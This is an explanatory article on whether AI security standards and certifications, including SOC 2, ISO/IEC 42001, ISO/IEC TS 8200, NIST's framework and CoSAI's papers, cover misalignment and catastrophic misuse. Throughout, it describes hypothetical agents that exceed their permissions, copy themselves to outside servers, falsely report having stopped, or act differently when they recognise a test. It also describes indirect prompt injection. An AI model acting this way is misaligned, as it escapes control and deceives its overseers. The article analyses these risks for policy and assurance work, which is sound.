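# Do security certifications and frameworks for AI systems cover alignment and catastrophic risk?

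## What security certifications, alignment and catastrophic risk are

A security certification is a statement by an independent body that an organisation, service or product meets a published standard. Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems obtain certifications, as software and cloud companies do, so that customers can rely on them without inspecting them in person. The practice comes from information security, where the main worry is an intruder who steals data or takes a service down. AI adds two further worries. People may use a capable system to cause harm on a very large scale, which is called catastrophic misuse. The system may also behave in ways that nobody intended, with no intruder involved, which is the problem of alignment. Whether a customer can learn anything about either risk from a certificate depends on what the standard requires and what the auditor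 checked.

### From standard to certificate

A standard is a document of requirements or guidance that an organization has agreed on and published, and that people can compare their practices against. The requirements are usually controls, which are specific safeguards or procedures, such as logging the actions of an AI agent (an AI system that plans and acts through software tools with limited human direction).

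For the logging control, the company writes a logging policy and switches the logs on. An auditor asks for the policy, picks some days from the past year and looks for the entries. A certification body reviews the findings and issues a certificate for the service. Each of these steps can leave something out. For example, the standard may require logs without requiring anybody to read them, in which case the company can hold a valid certificate while its logs record an agent misbehaving and nobody notices.

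ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the joint vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, distinguishes auditing from testing. Auditing means obtaining relevant information and evaluating objectively how far it meets the requirements, while testing means determining a characteristic of the thing itself by a set procedure. For example, an auditor can audit a logging control by reading the logging policy and interviewing an engineer. To test the control, the auditor would make the agent delete a file and then search the log for the deletion. An audit may include tests, but the definition does not require them.

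ISO/IEC also classify assessments by who performs them. An assessment is first-party if the organisation performs it on itself, second-party if a customer or another interested user performs it, and third-party if the assessor is independent and has no such interest. An internal audit is still first-party when the company hires and controls a consultant to run it. Certification is by definition third-party. Accreditation is a further check, in which an accreditation body vouches for the certifier's competence and impartiality.

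| Form of assurance | Who makes the statement | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | Nobody, unless an organisation claims to follow it | Guidance, with no certificate to earn |
| Self-assessment | The organisation | Its own answers about its own practice |
| Attestation | An independent auditor | A signed report on whether stated controls exist and work |
| Accredited certification | A certifier whose competence an accreditation body has checked | A certificate with a defined scope, which the certifier can suspend or withdraw |

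The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance, and an organisation that claims to follow it is making its own declaration (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). By contrast, accredited bodies certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate is typically valid for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation sets policy, assesses risk and improves, not how its product behaves.

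The usual attestation in the software industry is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), in which an accountant examines a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of time. (ISO/IEC use "attestation" for any statement of conformity, including a certificate, but here it has only the SOC 2 sense.) In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023), the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company described its system fairly and whether its controls gave reasonable assurance that it met its service commitments and system requirements. If a company has promised its customers nothing about how its model behaves, the auditor has little to measure that behavior against.

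Every such document has a scope statement that identifies the services, sites and systems under examination. The title page of ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) limits the report to one company's system, to controls relevant to security, and to the twelve months from 1 August 2024. A certificate also does not settle questions of law. Dhiman regards it as a category error to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence that a company complies with a statute.

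### Security and safety

Security and safety have different meanings in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Security means resilience to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code, while safety means being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction.

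An AI system can be secure but unsafe. For example, a model could help a paying customer design a weapon even if nobody can break into the developer's servers or steal the model. Security still affects safety, because someone who steals a model can remove any safeguards the developer built around it.

Whether a security standard covers alignment and catastrophic risk depends largely on its threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, by which route, and to what. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) points out that "threat modelling" in cybersecurity implies a threat actor, while some AI risks have no clear actor behind them. The drafters of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI preferred "risk modelling" for this reason. If a standard's threat model lists only attackers, it omits AI agents that go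 wrong on their own, and no controls for them will follow from it.

Security specialists can nonetheless treat misalignment as a security problem. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sorts the novel risks of agents into three groups: attacks through hostile data, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance because they pursue misaligned objectives. On this approach, a leak is a security failure whatever its cause. In the same notice, NIST asks respondents not to comment on the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. A security document can therefore include misalignment while excluding a form of misuse, which is a good reason to judge the two separately. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*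 (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring novel security threats and that established cybersecurity practice remains relevant but needs adapting.

### Misalignment, loss of control and catastrophic misuse

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend, without an attacker causing it. Bengio and colleagues describe a harmless case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location rather than the coin, and nothing in its training had exposed the difference. Misalignment can also begin with a badly chosen target. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers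 were correct, but did not make the systems more accurate.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an agent that manages a company's cloud servers might copy itself to machines elsewhere and keep running after the staff have revoked its access. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a similar definition from the EU Code of Practice: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

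Other definitions of loss of control use different thresholds. Bengio and colleagues apply the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so even a chatbot that bypasses one of its guardrails technically qualifies. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the literature and found no common, clear definition. In a standard, "loss of control" may therefore refer to anything from a failed content filter to human extinction, and only the standard's own wording can settle which.

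Experts also disagree about how likely the severe cases are. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for them: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the access and permissions to do damage. Ordinary security controls affect the last condition, because a rule that restricts what an agent may access also restrains a misaligned agent, even if the rule's author was thinking only of intruders.

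In catastrophic misuse, people use an AI system to cause very large and possibly irreversible harm, for example with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A small group might use a model to work out how to grow and release a dangerous pathogen. The model would be working well and doing what its users ask. Documents differ on how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. Chin's examples are several million deaths and severe disruption of the global social and political order. AI developers address such harm in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold.

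Misuse and loss of control can overlap, because a person could instruct a system to escape human control. Misuse differs from misalignment in the cause of the harm, though the outcome may look the same.

### One harmful action, two causes

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its customer database and its email, and the agent sends the entire customer list to an outside address.

An attacker may have hidden instructions in a web page that the agent read, which is called indirect prompt injection. Or perhaps nobody tampered with anything, and the agent sent the whole list because a manager had told it to settle a dispute with a supplier quickly and this was the fastest way to close the ticket. The email log entry and the harm to the customers are the same in both cases.

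The next customer would need different evidence about hijacking than about harm an agent causes unprompted. To test for hijacking, a tester plants hostile instructions in web pages, documents and messages and counts how often the agent obeys them. A low count is useful evidence, at least for the kinds of attack tested, but it reveals almost nothing about the agent that acted unprompted, which had no hostile text to resist. In announcing its request, NIST described this as harm "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". To test for it, the tester has to give the agent ordinary work many times, under realistic pressure, and watch for actions that nobody requested. Nobody knows in advance which task will bring out the behaviour. The results are also harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise evaluation prompts as tests, and an agent that recognises a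 test may behave differently at work.

Some safeguards work against both causes. If the company had blocked the agent from emailing customer data outside the firm, the list would have stayed inside in either case. A tester can check that block without knowing why the agent might try to send the data. But the check supports only the claim that the data cannot leave by email. The tester still wouldn't know what the agent would do if it had another route.

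### The coverage scale

Schemes differ too much in form to compare directly, so this reference compares them on its own coverage scale, which no standards body uses. The scale consists of four tests, each answered yes, partly or no.

1. **Is the risk named?** The text has to identify the risk in words that fit it. "Harmful output" is too loose, since an auditor could satisfy it by looking for insults.
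2. **Is a control required?** The organisation must have a safeguard against that risk in order to pass. A recommendation, or a control that the organisation may leave out, earns "partly" at best.
3. **Is its effect independently tested?** Somebody independent of the developer has to measure whether the safeguard works. Confirming that a document describes it is not enough.
4. **Does failure have a consequence?** A bad result must cost the organisation something, such as the suspension of its certificate or a fine.

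A control written for another purpose, like the block on outgoing email, may help by accident. Such a control does not count as coverage, because the next edition of the standard could drop it without anyone noticing the lost protection.

Each scheme gets two scores on the scale, one for catastrophic misuse and one for misalignment. The misalignment score includes loss of control that no person directed. With a single combined score, a strong result on one risk could hide a lack of any coverage of the other.

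The two passes can give opposite results for the same control. Suppose a standard requires the provider of an AI agent to screen users' requests and refuse any that seek help with biological weapons. Twice a year, an outside laboratory sends the agent 300 such requests in disguise, and the certifier suspends the certificate if the agent helps with more than three. The answer to all four tests is yes for catastrophic misuse involving biological weapons, but no for misalignment. For example, an agent that runs a laboratory's purchasing might order a restricted pathogen, unasked, because the order helps it meet a production target. The screen would not stop this because it checks only users' requests.

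Suppose the next edition also requires the provider to have a procedure for detecting dangerous actions that the agent starts without instruction and against its developers' and users' intentions. The standard now names misalignment and requires a control against it, so two answers are yes. But the auditor checks the new control only by reading the procedure, and the outside laboratory still sends the same 300 requests, so nobody has tested the control's effect. On consequences the answer is "partly", because the provider loses its certificate for having no procedure but not for having one that never catches anything.

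## Who writes AI security standards and how their working groups set the scope

Whether a standard names a risk, the first test on the coverage scale, often depends on the scope that the standards body gave its working group before anyone drafted a control. The scope is a short statement of the subjects the group may write about. Volunteers propose topics within it, editors turn them into text, and members comment and vote. Suppose a volunteer proposes a control against agents that copy themselves to outside servers on their own initiative. If the group's scope is attacks on AI systems, the chair can reply that the risk involves no attacker and the proposal belongs with another committee. The chair can turn the proposal away without disputing that the risk is real, and the published standard will not mention the exchange.

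A standard can also omit a risk because nobody in its working group raised it. Cloud-security engineers will mostly propose the risks they meet at work, even if the scope allows others.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project that publishes guidance on protecting AI systems. It started in July 2024 with Google and thirteen other founding members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, according to *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* by Google's Adkins and Venables (2024). Meta became a sponsor in February 2026 (CoSAI, 2026). Several of these companies also write safety frameworks about catastrophic risk, so if CoSAI's documents leave that risk out, it is probably not because the members are unaware of it.

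OASIS Open, an international consortium for standards and open-source software, hosts the project. A Project Governing Board defines the workstreams and approves official publications. According to CoSAI's FAQ, each sponsoring organisation has one voting representative on the board, which also includes one representative of the Technical Steering Committee. The steering committee advises on technical matters, and its members come from the sponsors, with appointed seats for academia, non-profits and government. But anyone who signs a contributor licence agreement may draft text or comment on it, and CoSAI's *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI* confirms that people can join a workstream without being sponsors.

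Sponsors pay annual dues for a vote in CoSAI. CoSAI's *Join Us* lists dues of $70,000 for a premier sponsor and between $2,600 and $31,500 for a company that joins as a general sponsor, depending on how many people it employs. According to OASIS Open, both kinds of sponsor get a board seat and decide which documents advance towards becoming OASIS standards and when approved work goes to bodies such as ISO and IEC. A nine-person company concerned about misaligned agents could therefore get one vote, the same as Google, for $2,600 a year, but it would still have to persuade the rest of the board.

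CoSAI began with three workstreams. One extends SLSA, a scheme for recording how software was made and who handled it, to AI models. Another helps defenders prepare for attackers who use AI. The third, on governance, is drawing up a list of risks and controls, with a checklist and a scorecard that companies can use on their own products. CoSAI later added a workstream on agentic systems, which it says is meant to develop secure design patterns for them and update the threat models for AI use.

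The governance workstream has come closest to addressing frontier AI risk, at least in its plans. CoSAI lists "responsible scaling policies", Anthropic's name for its own safety framework, among the workstream's proposed deliverables. But CoSAI's review of its second year (2026) lists six publications from September 2025 to May 2026 and three more on the way, and none of the nine titles suggests such a policy.

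### What the charter includes and leaves out

In its 2024 charter, CoSAI calls its scope "broad by design" and defines it as building, integrating, deploying and operating AI systems securely, with the aim of reducing security risks specific to AI. The examples are mostly attacks:

- theft of the model
- poisoning of the training data
- prompt injection
- "scaled abuse prevention", which the charter does not explain
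- several ways of extracting private or confidential information from a model or its training data

In a separate passage, CoSAI says it does not expect to cover misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, malware generation, phishing content, and "other topics in the domain of content safety".

Misalignment and loss of control appear in neither passage, but they are not excluded either. Because CoSAI lists the in-scope risks only as examples, a workstream could take up misaligned agents as an AI-specific security risk without amending the charter, but it could also leave them out indefinitely.

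CoSAI's scope is less clear on misuse. It explicitly excludes malware generation, so it doesn't cover a model that writes malware for a paying customer. Yet one of its founding workstreams aims to counter the offensive cyber abilities of AI models and plans to recommend ways to prevent abuse of public language models. Roughly, CoSAI helps potential victims prepare for AI-assisted attacks but has said little about what a developer's model should refuse to do. Biological and chemical weapons appear on neither list. A drafter could classify them as content safety, because the harm starts with text that a model produces, or as scaled abuse.

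CoSAI restated its scope in May 2026, in a note at the end of its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which assigns an accountable party to each component of an AI system. The note excludes more subjects than the project's charter does, adding ethics, explainability, consumer privacy, deepfakes and "safety", which it does not define. If "safety" includes harm from malfunction, as it does for Bengio and colleagues, then most of misalignment is now outside the project's scope. The note is a disclosure attached to one paper, so it does not amend the charter. Still, a volunteer who proposed a control against misaligned agents today would have a harder time than in 2024, because the chair could cite the exclusion of "safety".

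### Misbehaving agents in CoSAI's papers

In announcing its principles for agentic systems, CoSAI (2025) asked for "continuous validation of alignment with intended purposes and expected outcomes" and for procedures to quarantine rogue agents. It also said that real-time alignment verification needs immediate research. The principles therefore ask companies to continuously validate something that, by CoSAI's own account, nobody yet knows how to verify in real time.

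CoSAI's *The Future of Agentic Security* (2026) is built around a composite incident in which an agent detects an outage, uses the logs to trace it to a recent code change, and asks a second agent for a patch, which then waits for an engineer's approval. The contributors ask how an attacker could exploit each stage, for example by hiding instructions in the logs or taking over the agent that coordinates the others. Their list of ten open research problems does not include misalignment. The paper mentions "goal drift" once, as one of three reasons an agent's permissions might stop matching what it is doing.

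Under the heading of adversarial threat modelling, the paper includes one hazard that needs no attacker. An agent with too many privileges might behave "like a panicked human SRE" (a site reliability engineer, who keeps services running) and patch the live system directly, skipping review and testing. The paper recommends giving agents no direct write access to production, so that every change has to pass through a repository and a human reviewer. That would work whatever the agent's reasons were. The recommended monitoring is weaker here, because a supervising agent suspends a suspect agent when it detects malicious intent with high confidence, and an agent trying to end an outage has no malicious intent to detect.

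The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* puts safety outside its scope, yet an example table in the paper includes existential risk. The table sets out five levels of human intervention, starting with soft guidance. A "safety violation" calls for a halt within ten seconds on the authority of an incident commander. The highest level is an emergency shutdown, triggered by "existential risk" and authorised by the chief information security officer or another executive. CoSAI does not explain what would count as an existential risk or how a security officer would recognise one.

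That table doesn't amount to coverage, because CoSAI describes the framework's compliance controls as illustrations rather than requirements, and the paper is outside OASIS's standards track. The paper does describe immediate human intervention as a "critical requirement" for all autonomous agents, and it calls for logs of human overrides and of attempts to cross a boundary. Auditors could usefully borrow these ideas, but they can't fail a company for ignoring them, because CoSAI doesn't certify anyone.

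CoSAI also uses lists of risks donated by companies. Google donated data from its Secure AI Framework in September 2025, and CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) presents the resulting risk map as a common language for the field. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* has fifteen entries, most of them about attacks or data handling, and one called "Rogue Actions". A company's internal list can thus become the starting point for an industry's vocabulary. Volunteers can add missing risks later, but only if they notice them.

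### The Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), which runs its own certification programme, relies on volunteers. Anyone can join its working groups, and a volunteer may spend fifteen minutes on a nearly finished paper or write one from scratch. Outside security professionals can comment on drafts before publication. CSA's *Controls Catalog* names the group that extends CSA's cloud controls to AI and other technologies. The group's remit covers control objectives for "cybersecurity, privacy, safety, and accountability", so a proposal about misaligned agents would be within scope.

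The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has an AI Safety Working Group that brings together people from industry, government, academia and civil society. It writes guidance on security, governance, assurance, ethics and societal impact, a far wider scope than CoSAI's. That scope does not guarantee that the group will cover any particular topic, and it could spend years on bias and privacy. CSA has gone further by planning a Catastrophic Risk Annex, for which it has a separate Expert Group. It also has an AI foundation, the CSAI Foundation.

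OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community best known for its lists of common software weaknesses. Anyone may contribute, and each project's leaders decide what goes in. Its relevant projects are the GenAI Security Project, which includes work on agents, and the AI Exchange, an online guide to AI threats and controls. OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* shows how informally a project can widen its scope. It includes a control that asks organisations to run an AI governance programme, which should set operational boundaries, including a list of prohibited autonomous actions. Contributors could include this control without a vote on a charter. They concede that "one could argue that this control is out of scope for cybersecurity", but keep it because it gets security work started.

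### ISO/IEC, the European committees and NIST

The formal standards bodies move more slowly and define their scope more strictly. ISO and IEC develop their information-technology standards in a joint committee, JTC 1, which divides the work among subcommittees. SC 27 is responsible for information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection, and SC 42 for AI. The members of both are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, which nominate the experts who draft the standards. Companies cannot be members. Each new project needs a written proposal with a scope, a successful ballot, and several countries willing to supply experts. A risk will not get a project unless a national body proposes one, even if many individual experts are worried about it.

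SC 42 has a working group on trustworthiness, which covers robustness, transparency, bias and safety. Misalignment fits there more easily than in SC 27, whose experts focus on protecting information from attackers. But SC 27 specialises in the access limits and logs that would be used to contain a misaligned agent.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, handle AI in a joint committee called JTC 21. National bodies nominate the experts and vote. The European Commission set much of the committee's scope in 2023, when it requested standards to support the EU's AI Act. The request covered ten subjects for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. JTC 21 gave cybersecurity its own working group and divided the other subjects among groups for operational, engineering, and foundational and societal aspects. Human oversight is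 closely related to loss of control. However, "high-risk" in the Act refers mainly to uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and an expert can write a sound standard for supervising a hiring tool without considering an agent that resists shutdown.

ETSI, the third European standards organisation, lets companies, universities and public bodies join directly. Its technical committee on AI is called Securing Artificial Intelligence, so anyone who raises misalignment there has to present it as a security problem.

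NIST works differently because its own staff decide what its guidance covers. They publish a request for information or a draft, take comments from anyone, and choose what to adopt, so they can put a risk in scope without winning a ballot. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this for misaligned objectives in its January 2026 request about agent security. A request for comments is an early step, and staff can still drop the subject before they publish guidance.

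| Body | Who may take part | Who decides | Time to publication | Likeliest home for misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Anyone; sponsors pay for a vote | Governing board | No fixed period; six papers in nine months | Workstream on agentic systems |
| CSA | Anyone | CSA, after open peer review | Varies by project | AI Safety Working Group |
| OWASP | Anyone | Project leaders | No fixed period | GenAI Security Project's work on agents |
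| ISO/IEC JTC 1 | Experts whom national bodies nominate | National bodies, one vote each | Usually planned at 18 to 36 months | SC 42's trustworthiness group |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts whom European national bodies nominate | National bodies | Several years; it missed the original 2025 deadline | Whichever group handles risk management or human oversight |
| ETSI | Member organisations | Members, and national bodies for full European Standards | Varies by type of document | Securing Artificial Intelligence committee |
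| NIST | Anyone may comment | NIST staff | About 18 months for the AI Risk Management Framework | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

The last column is a judgement from each body's remit. None of these groups has "misalignment" or "loss of control" in its title.

### The case for a narrow scope

One good reason to limit security working groups to security is expertise. People who can specify how an agent should prove its identity to a database may know nothing about how training shapes a model's aims. A control they wrote on that subject could be worse than none, because companies would comply with it and feel safe.

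Speed is another reason to keep the scope narrow. CoSAI published its guidance on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, in January 2026 and by July had listed a second version as forthcoming. A committee that first had to agree on what counts as misaligned would have struggled to keep that pace. Narrow scopes also reduce overlap, which practitioners complain about. When the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, helped to set up a coordinating group called MOSAIC, its chief AI officer said that students who ask which AI security framework to follow "get different answers from their respected sources". CoSAI says it works with other organisations partly to avoid duplicating effort, and it lists the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on frontier AI safety, as one of them.

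The principle that a standard should contain only what an auditor can check is a weaker reason to leave out misalignment than it sounds, even though nobody can yet check whether a model is aligned. Auditors can test for prompt injection, but CoSAI's contributors accept that a proof that a language model will never obey an injected instruction is "currently considered theoretically impossible". They still write about prompt injection at length, and they recommend containment: fewer permissions, short-lived computing environments, and logs that the agent cannot alter. Standards could set the same limits to address misalignment, since an auditor can check them without knowing the agent's aims.

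Expertise and speed are therefore better reasons than testability for dividing the labour, but the division succeeds only if someone else takes on the remaining work.

### Whether misalignment has an owner

Critics can argue that no committee takes responsibility for misalignment because the work is split between security committees and trustworthiness committees. The security committees regard misalignment as a safety matter, and the trustworthiness committees are busy with bias, transparency and the law's list of high-risk uses.

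CoSAI's record fits the first half of that claim fairly well. Its 2026 note calls safety important but beyond its scope, and doesn't say who should deal with it. Coordination between standards bodies may not help much. The Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) describes an effort to produce clear, consistent guidance for securing AI, and the charter members include CSA, CoSAI, NIST and two OWASP projects. CSA and OWASP have also joined CoSAI's steering committee. If these groups agree on a shared list of risks that contains only attacks, a company that consults several frameworks will find the same omission in each. But NIST has already described misaligned objectives as a security concern in writing, and CSA plans an annex on catastrophic risk, so either could bring the subject to the others.

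The second half of the claim is weaker, because SC 42's trustworthiness group, CSA's AI Safety Working Group and NIST's center all have remits wide enough to take on misalignment. But none of them is obliged to. Every reviewer would object if an editor left prompt injection out of an AI security standard, whereas editors can leave out misalignment because each committee can say it is another committee's job.

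The standards bodies have in effect divided the work on misalignment, which the claim also treats as a single task. Bengio and colleagues' conditions for a severe loss of control include an agent's propensity to undermine control and the access that would let it do damage. CoSAI, OWASP and SC 27 all address access through their work on permissions, isolation and logging. In the earlier example of the agent that emailed out a customer list to close a ticket, a security group would readily write the rule that blocks the email. But no group described here is clearly responsible for requiring someone to measure propensity, which in this case means finding out how often the agent would try to send it.

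## Organisation-wide standards: SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Customers most often ask an AI company for documents that describe how the company runs itself. A buyer's security team will usually ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and may now ask for ISO/IEC 42001 certification too. Many companies also claim to follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat it as an expected baseline. All four have to suit very different organisations, from a bank with one chatbot to a developer of frontier models, so they contain few requirements about particular harms. They can cover severe AI risk only where a general requirement is broad enough to include it.

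### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and HITRUST

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria that accountants use for SOC 2 reports. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report must cover security, and the company chooses which of the others to include. Under security, the accountant checks, for example, who can log in to the system, how the company approves changes to its software, and how it responds to incidents.

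Processing integrity is the SOC 2 category closest to an AI model's behaviour, because it concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's invoices pays one twice to stop a supplier from cancelling an order. An accountant examining processing integrity might well object that nobody had to approve the second payment. But the accountant judges the processing against the company's own objectives for the service, and the company can leave this category out of the examination.

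ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to have an information-security management system. The company must identify risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information, decide how to treat them, and compare its chosen controls with the 93 listed in an annex. An AI developer's most valuable information includes its model weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. An auditor would expect the developer to limit and log access to them. These controls make it harder for a thief to obtain the model and misuse it catastrophically, but the developer could keep its certificate while selling access to the same model with no safeguards.

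HITRUST, a US organisation best known for security certification in healthcare, offers an AI security certification as an add-on to its general assessments. The add-on has up to 44 requirements for AI systems in use, mostly to protect against attacks such as poisoned training data, prompt injection and model theft. HITRUST's list of threats also includes excessive agency, where an application has more permissions or independence than its job needs. An outside assessor has to check the limits on permissions, which also restrain a misaligned agent. The assessor does not have to check what the agent tries to do within those limits.

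### ISO/IEC 42001 from clause 4 to clause 10

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system. It has the same clause structure as ISO/IEC 27001 and the quality standard ISO 9001, so a company that already holds one of those certificates can extend its existing procedures. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. A company that trains a large model and sells access to it would work through them roughly as follows:

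- Clause 4, context. The company identifies its role (for example, producer or provider of AI), works out who has an interest in its systems, and sets the boundary of the management system. It may draw that boundary around a single product.
- Clause 5, leadership. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- Clause 6, planning. The company writes criteria for acceptable and unacceptable risk, assesses its risks against them, chooses treatments, and sets up a process for assessing the impact of its systems on people outside the company.
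- Clause 7, support. It provides staff, training and documentation.
- Clause 8, operation. It carries out the plan and repeats the assessments at intervals or when something important changes.
- Clause 9, performance evaluation. It monitors results, audits itself and reports to senior managers.
- Clause 10, improvement. It corrects whatever failed to meet the requirements.

Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Several would help against severe risks if a company chose to apply them to those risks.

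| Control objective | Controls | Where severe risk could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for AI | 3 | The policy could rule out certain capabilities or uses |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Staff need a way to report concerns |
| Resources for AI systems | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing power and expertise |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Effects on individuals, groups and societies |
| AI system life cycle | 9 | Testing before release, monitoring in use, event logs |
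| Data | 5 | Origin and quality of the training data |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Outsiders' reports of harm, and notices of incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Objectives for responsible use, and limits on intended use |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Who is responsible for what along the supply chain |

The company can exclude any of the 38 controls if it gives a reason, and it can add its own. It compares the treatments it chose under clause 6 with the annex and writes a statement of applicability, which records whether it applies each control and why. The certifier's auditors read this statement alongside the risk assessment, then interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what it wrote down. They check part of the system again at yearly surveillance audits.

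### How a company chooses its own risks

ISO/IEC 42001 does not list risks that every company must assess. Dhiman notes that it leaves the definition of unacceptable or high risk to context, contract or law. The company's own criteria therefore determine much of what the auditor sees.

Suppose two developers have equally capable models. The first lists two severe risks in its register, that a customer might get help with a pathogen and that an agent might copy itself to servers outside the company. It screens requests to address the pathogen risk and restricts outgoing connections to address the copying risk. The second developer lists only biased answers, outages and privacy complaints, so its statement of applicability includes no screening for biological weapons. Both companies hold their reviews, keep their records and correct their mistakes, and both receive the same certificate. A customer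 who sees only the certificates cannot tell which company has controls for the severe risks.

An auditor might ask the second developer why its risk register omits weapons. The standard requires a risk assessment that can produce consistent and valid results, and the auditor could argue that this one misses an obvious risk. But the developer could show minutes of a meeting where managers judged the risk remote, and the auditor would have no clause to cite that names weapons or loss of control.

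The impact assessment gives the auditor a better argument, because it covers consequences for individuals, groups and societies as well as the company's own losses. According to Dhiman, the standard requires one when a system has high potential impact, which again depends partly on the company's judgement. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on carrying out and documenting the assessment, including foreseeable uses the developer did not intend. Anyone who applied it carefully to a general-purpose model could hardly avoid considering weapons. But it is only guidance, and a company could just as easily interpret "society" to mean employment, discrimination and energy use, and satisfy an auditor with an assessment that covered only those.

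Companies have a fair argument for this freedom. If ISO and IEC made every certificate holder assess whether its system could help build a biological weapon, a nine-person firm with a tool for sorting job applications would spend money on a pointless assessment. But a standard can attach a requirement to a role or a type of system, so this argument doesn't justify exempting developers of the most capable models. The standard already has an annex of AI-specific risk sources, which Dhiman describes as including model drift and lack of explainability. ISO and IEC could add badly specified objectives to it without changing the standard's structure, although companies may treat the annex as background reading.

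The freedom can also help a company that takes severe risk seriously. A developer with a safety framework could put it inside its management system, and an outside auditor would then check each year whether staff followed it. If the framework required tests before release and the company skipped them, the auditor could record a failure and the certifier could eventually suspend the certificate. The company could also avoid that outcome by rewriting the framework before the audit, as long as it followed its own procedure for changing documents. (The Cloud Security Alliance builds on ISO/IEC 42001 in its own AI certification, STAR for AI.)

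### Controllability in ISO/IEC TS 8200

ISO and IEC have also published a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), on the controllability of automated AI systems. A system is controllable in this sense if a person or another external agent can intervene in how it functions. The specification covers observing and changing the system's state, the process and cost of transferring control, uncertainty during the transfer, and ways to check that all of this works.

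A driver who takes over from an automated car needs to know how fast the car is going and what it was about to do. The handover takes several seconds, during which somebody or something has to steer. Similarly, if an administrator stops an AI agent halfway through moving a database, the records may be split between the old location and the new one, so an abrupt stop could do more damage than a slow one. An organisation that had worked through TS 8200 would probably have planned for this.

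The specification's scope does not mention a system that hides its state or tries to keep control, and its approach works best when the system cooperates. Unlike a car, a misaligned agent might have a reason to report its state falsely, for example by saying it had stopped while it continued to run elsewhere. Testing the handover would reveal little about this if the agent had no reason to resist during the test. Some ways of intervening need no cooperation, such as revoking the agent's passwords or cutting power to the machine. A company could use these to meet the specification's aims, but it would have to think of the uncooperative case on its own.

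### The four functions of NIST's framework

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions, which organisations repeat over a system's life:

1. Govern covers policies, roles and the organisation's attitude to risk.
2. Map covers the system's context and what could go wrong.
3. Measure covers tests, metrics and the tracking of known risks.
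4. Manage covers decisions about which risks to reduce, accept or avoid, and whether to proceed at all.

NIST lists outcomes under each function and leaves the method to the organisation. For the agent that emailed out the customer list, someone would approve its access to the database (Govern), record a leak as a possible impact (Map), run trial tasks and count unwanted emails (Measure), and decide whether the agent was fit for use (Manage).

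Two of the outcomes are relevant to misalignment, though neither uses the word. Under Manage 2.4, organisations should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, which would include an agent that pursued an aim of its own. Under Measure 1.1, organisations should document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. A developer that had no reliable way to find out how often its agent would undermine its overseers should therefore at least document that.

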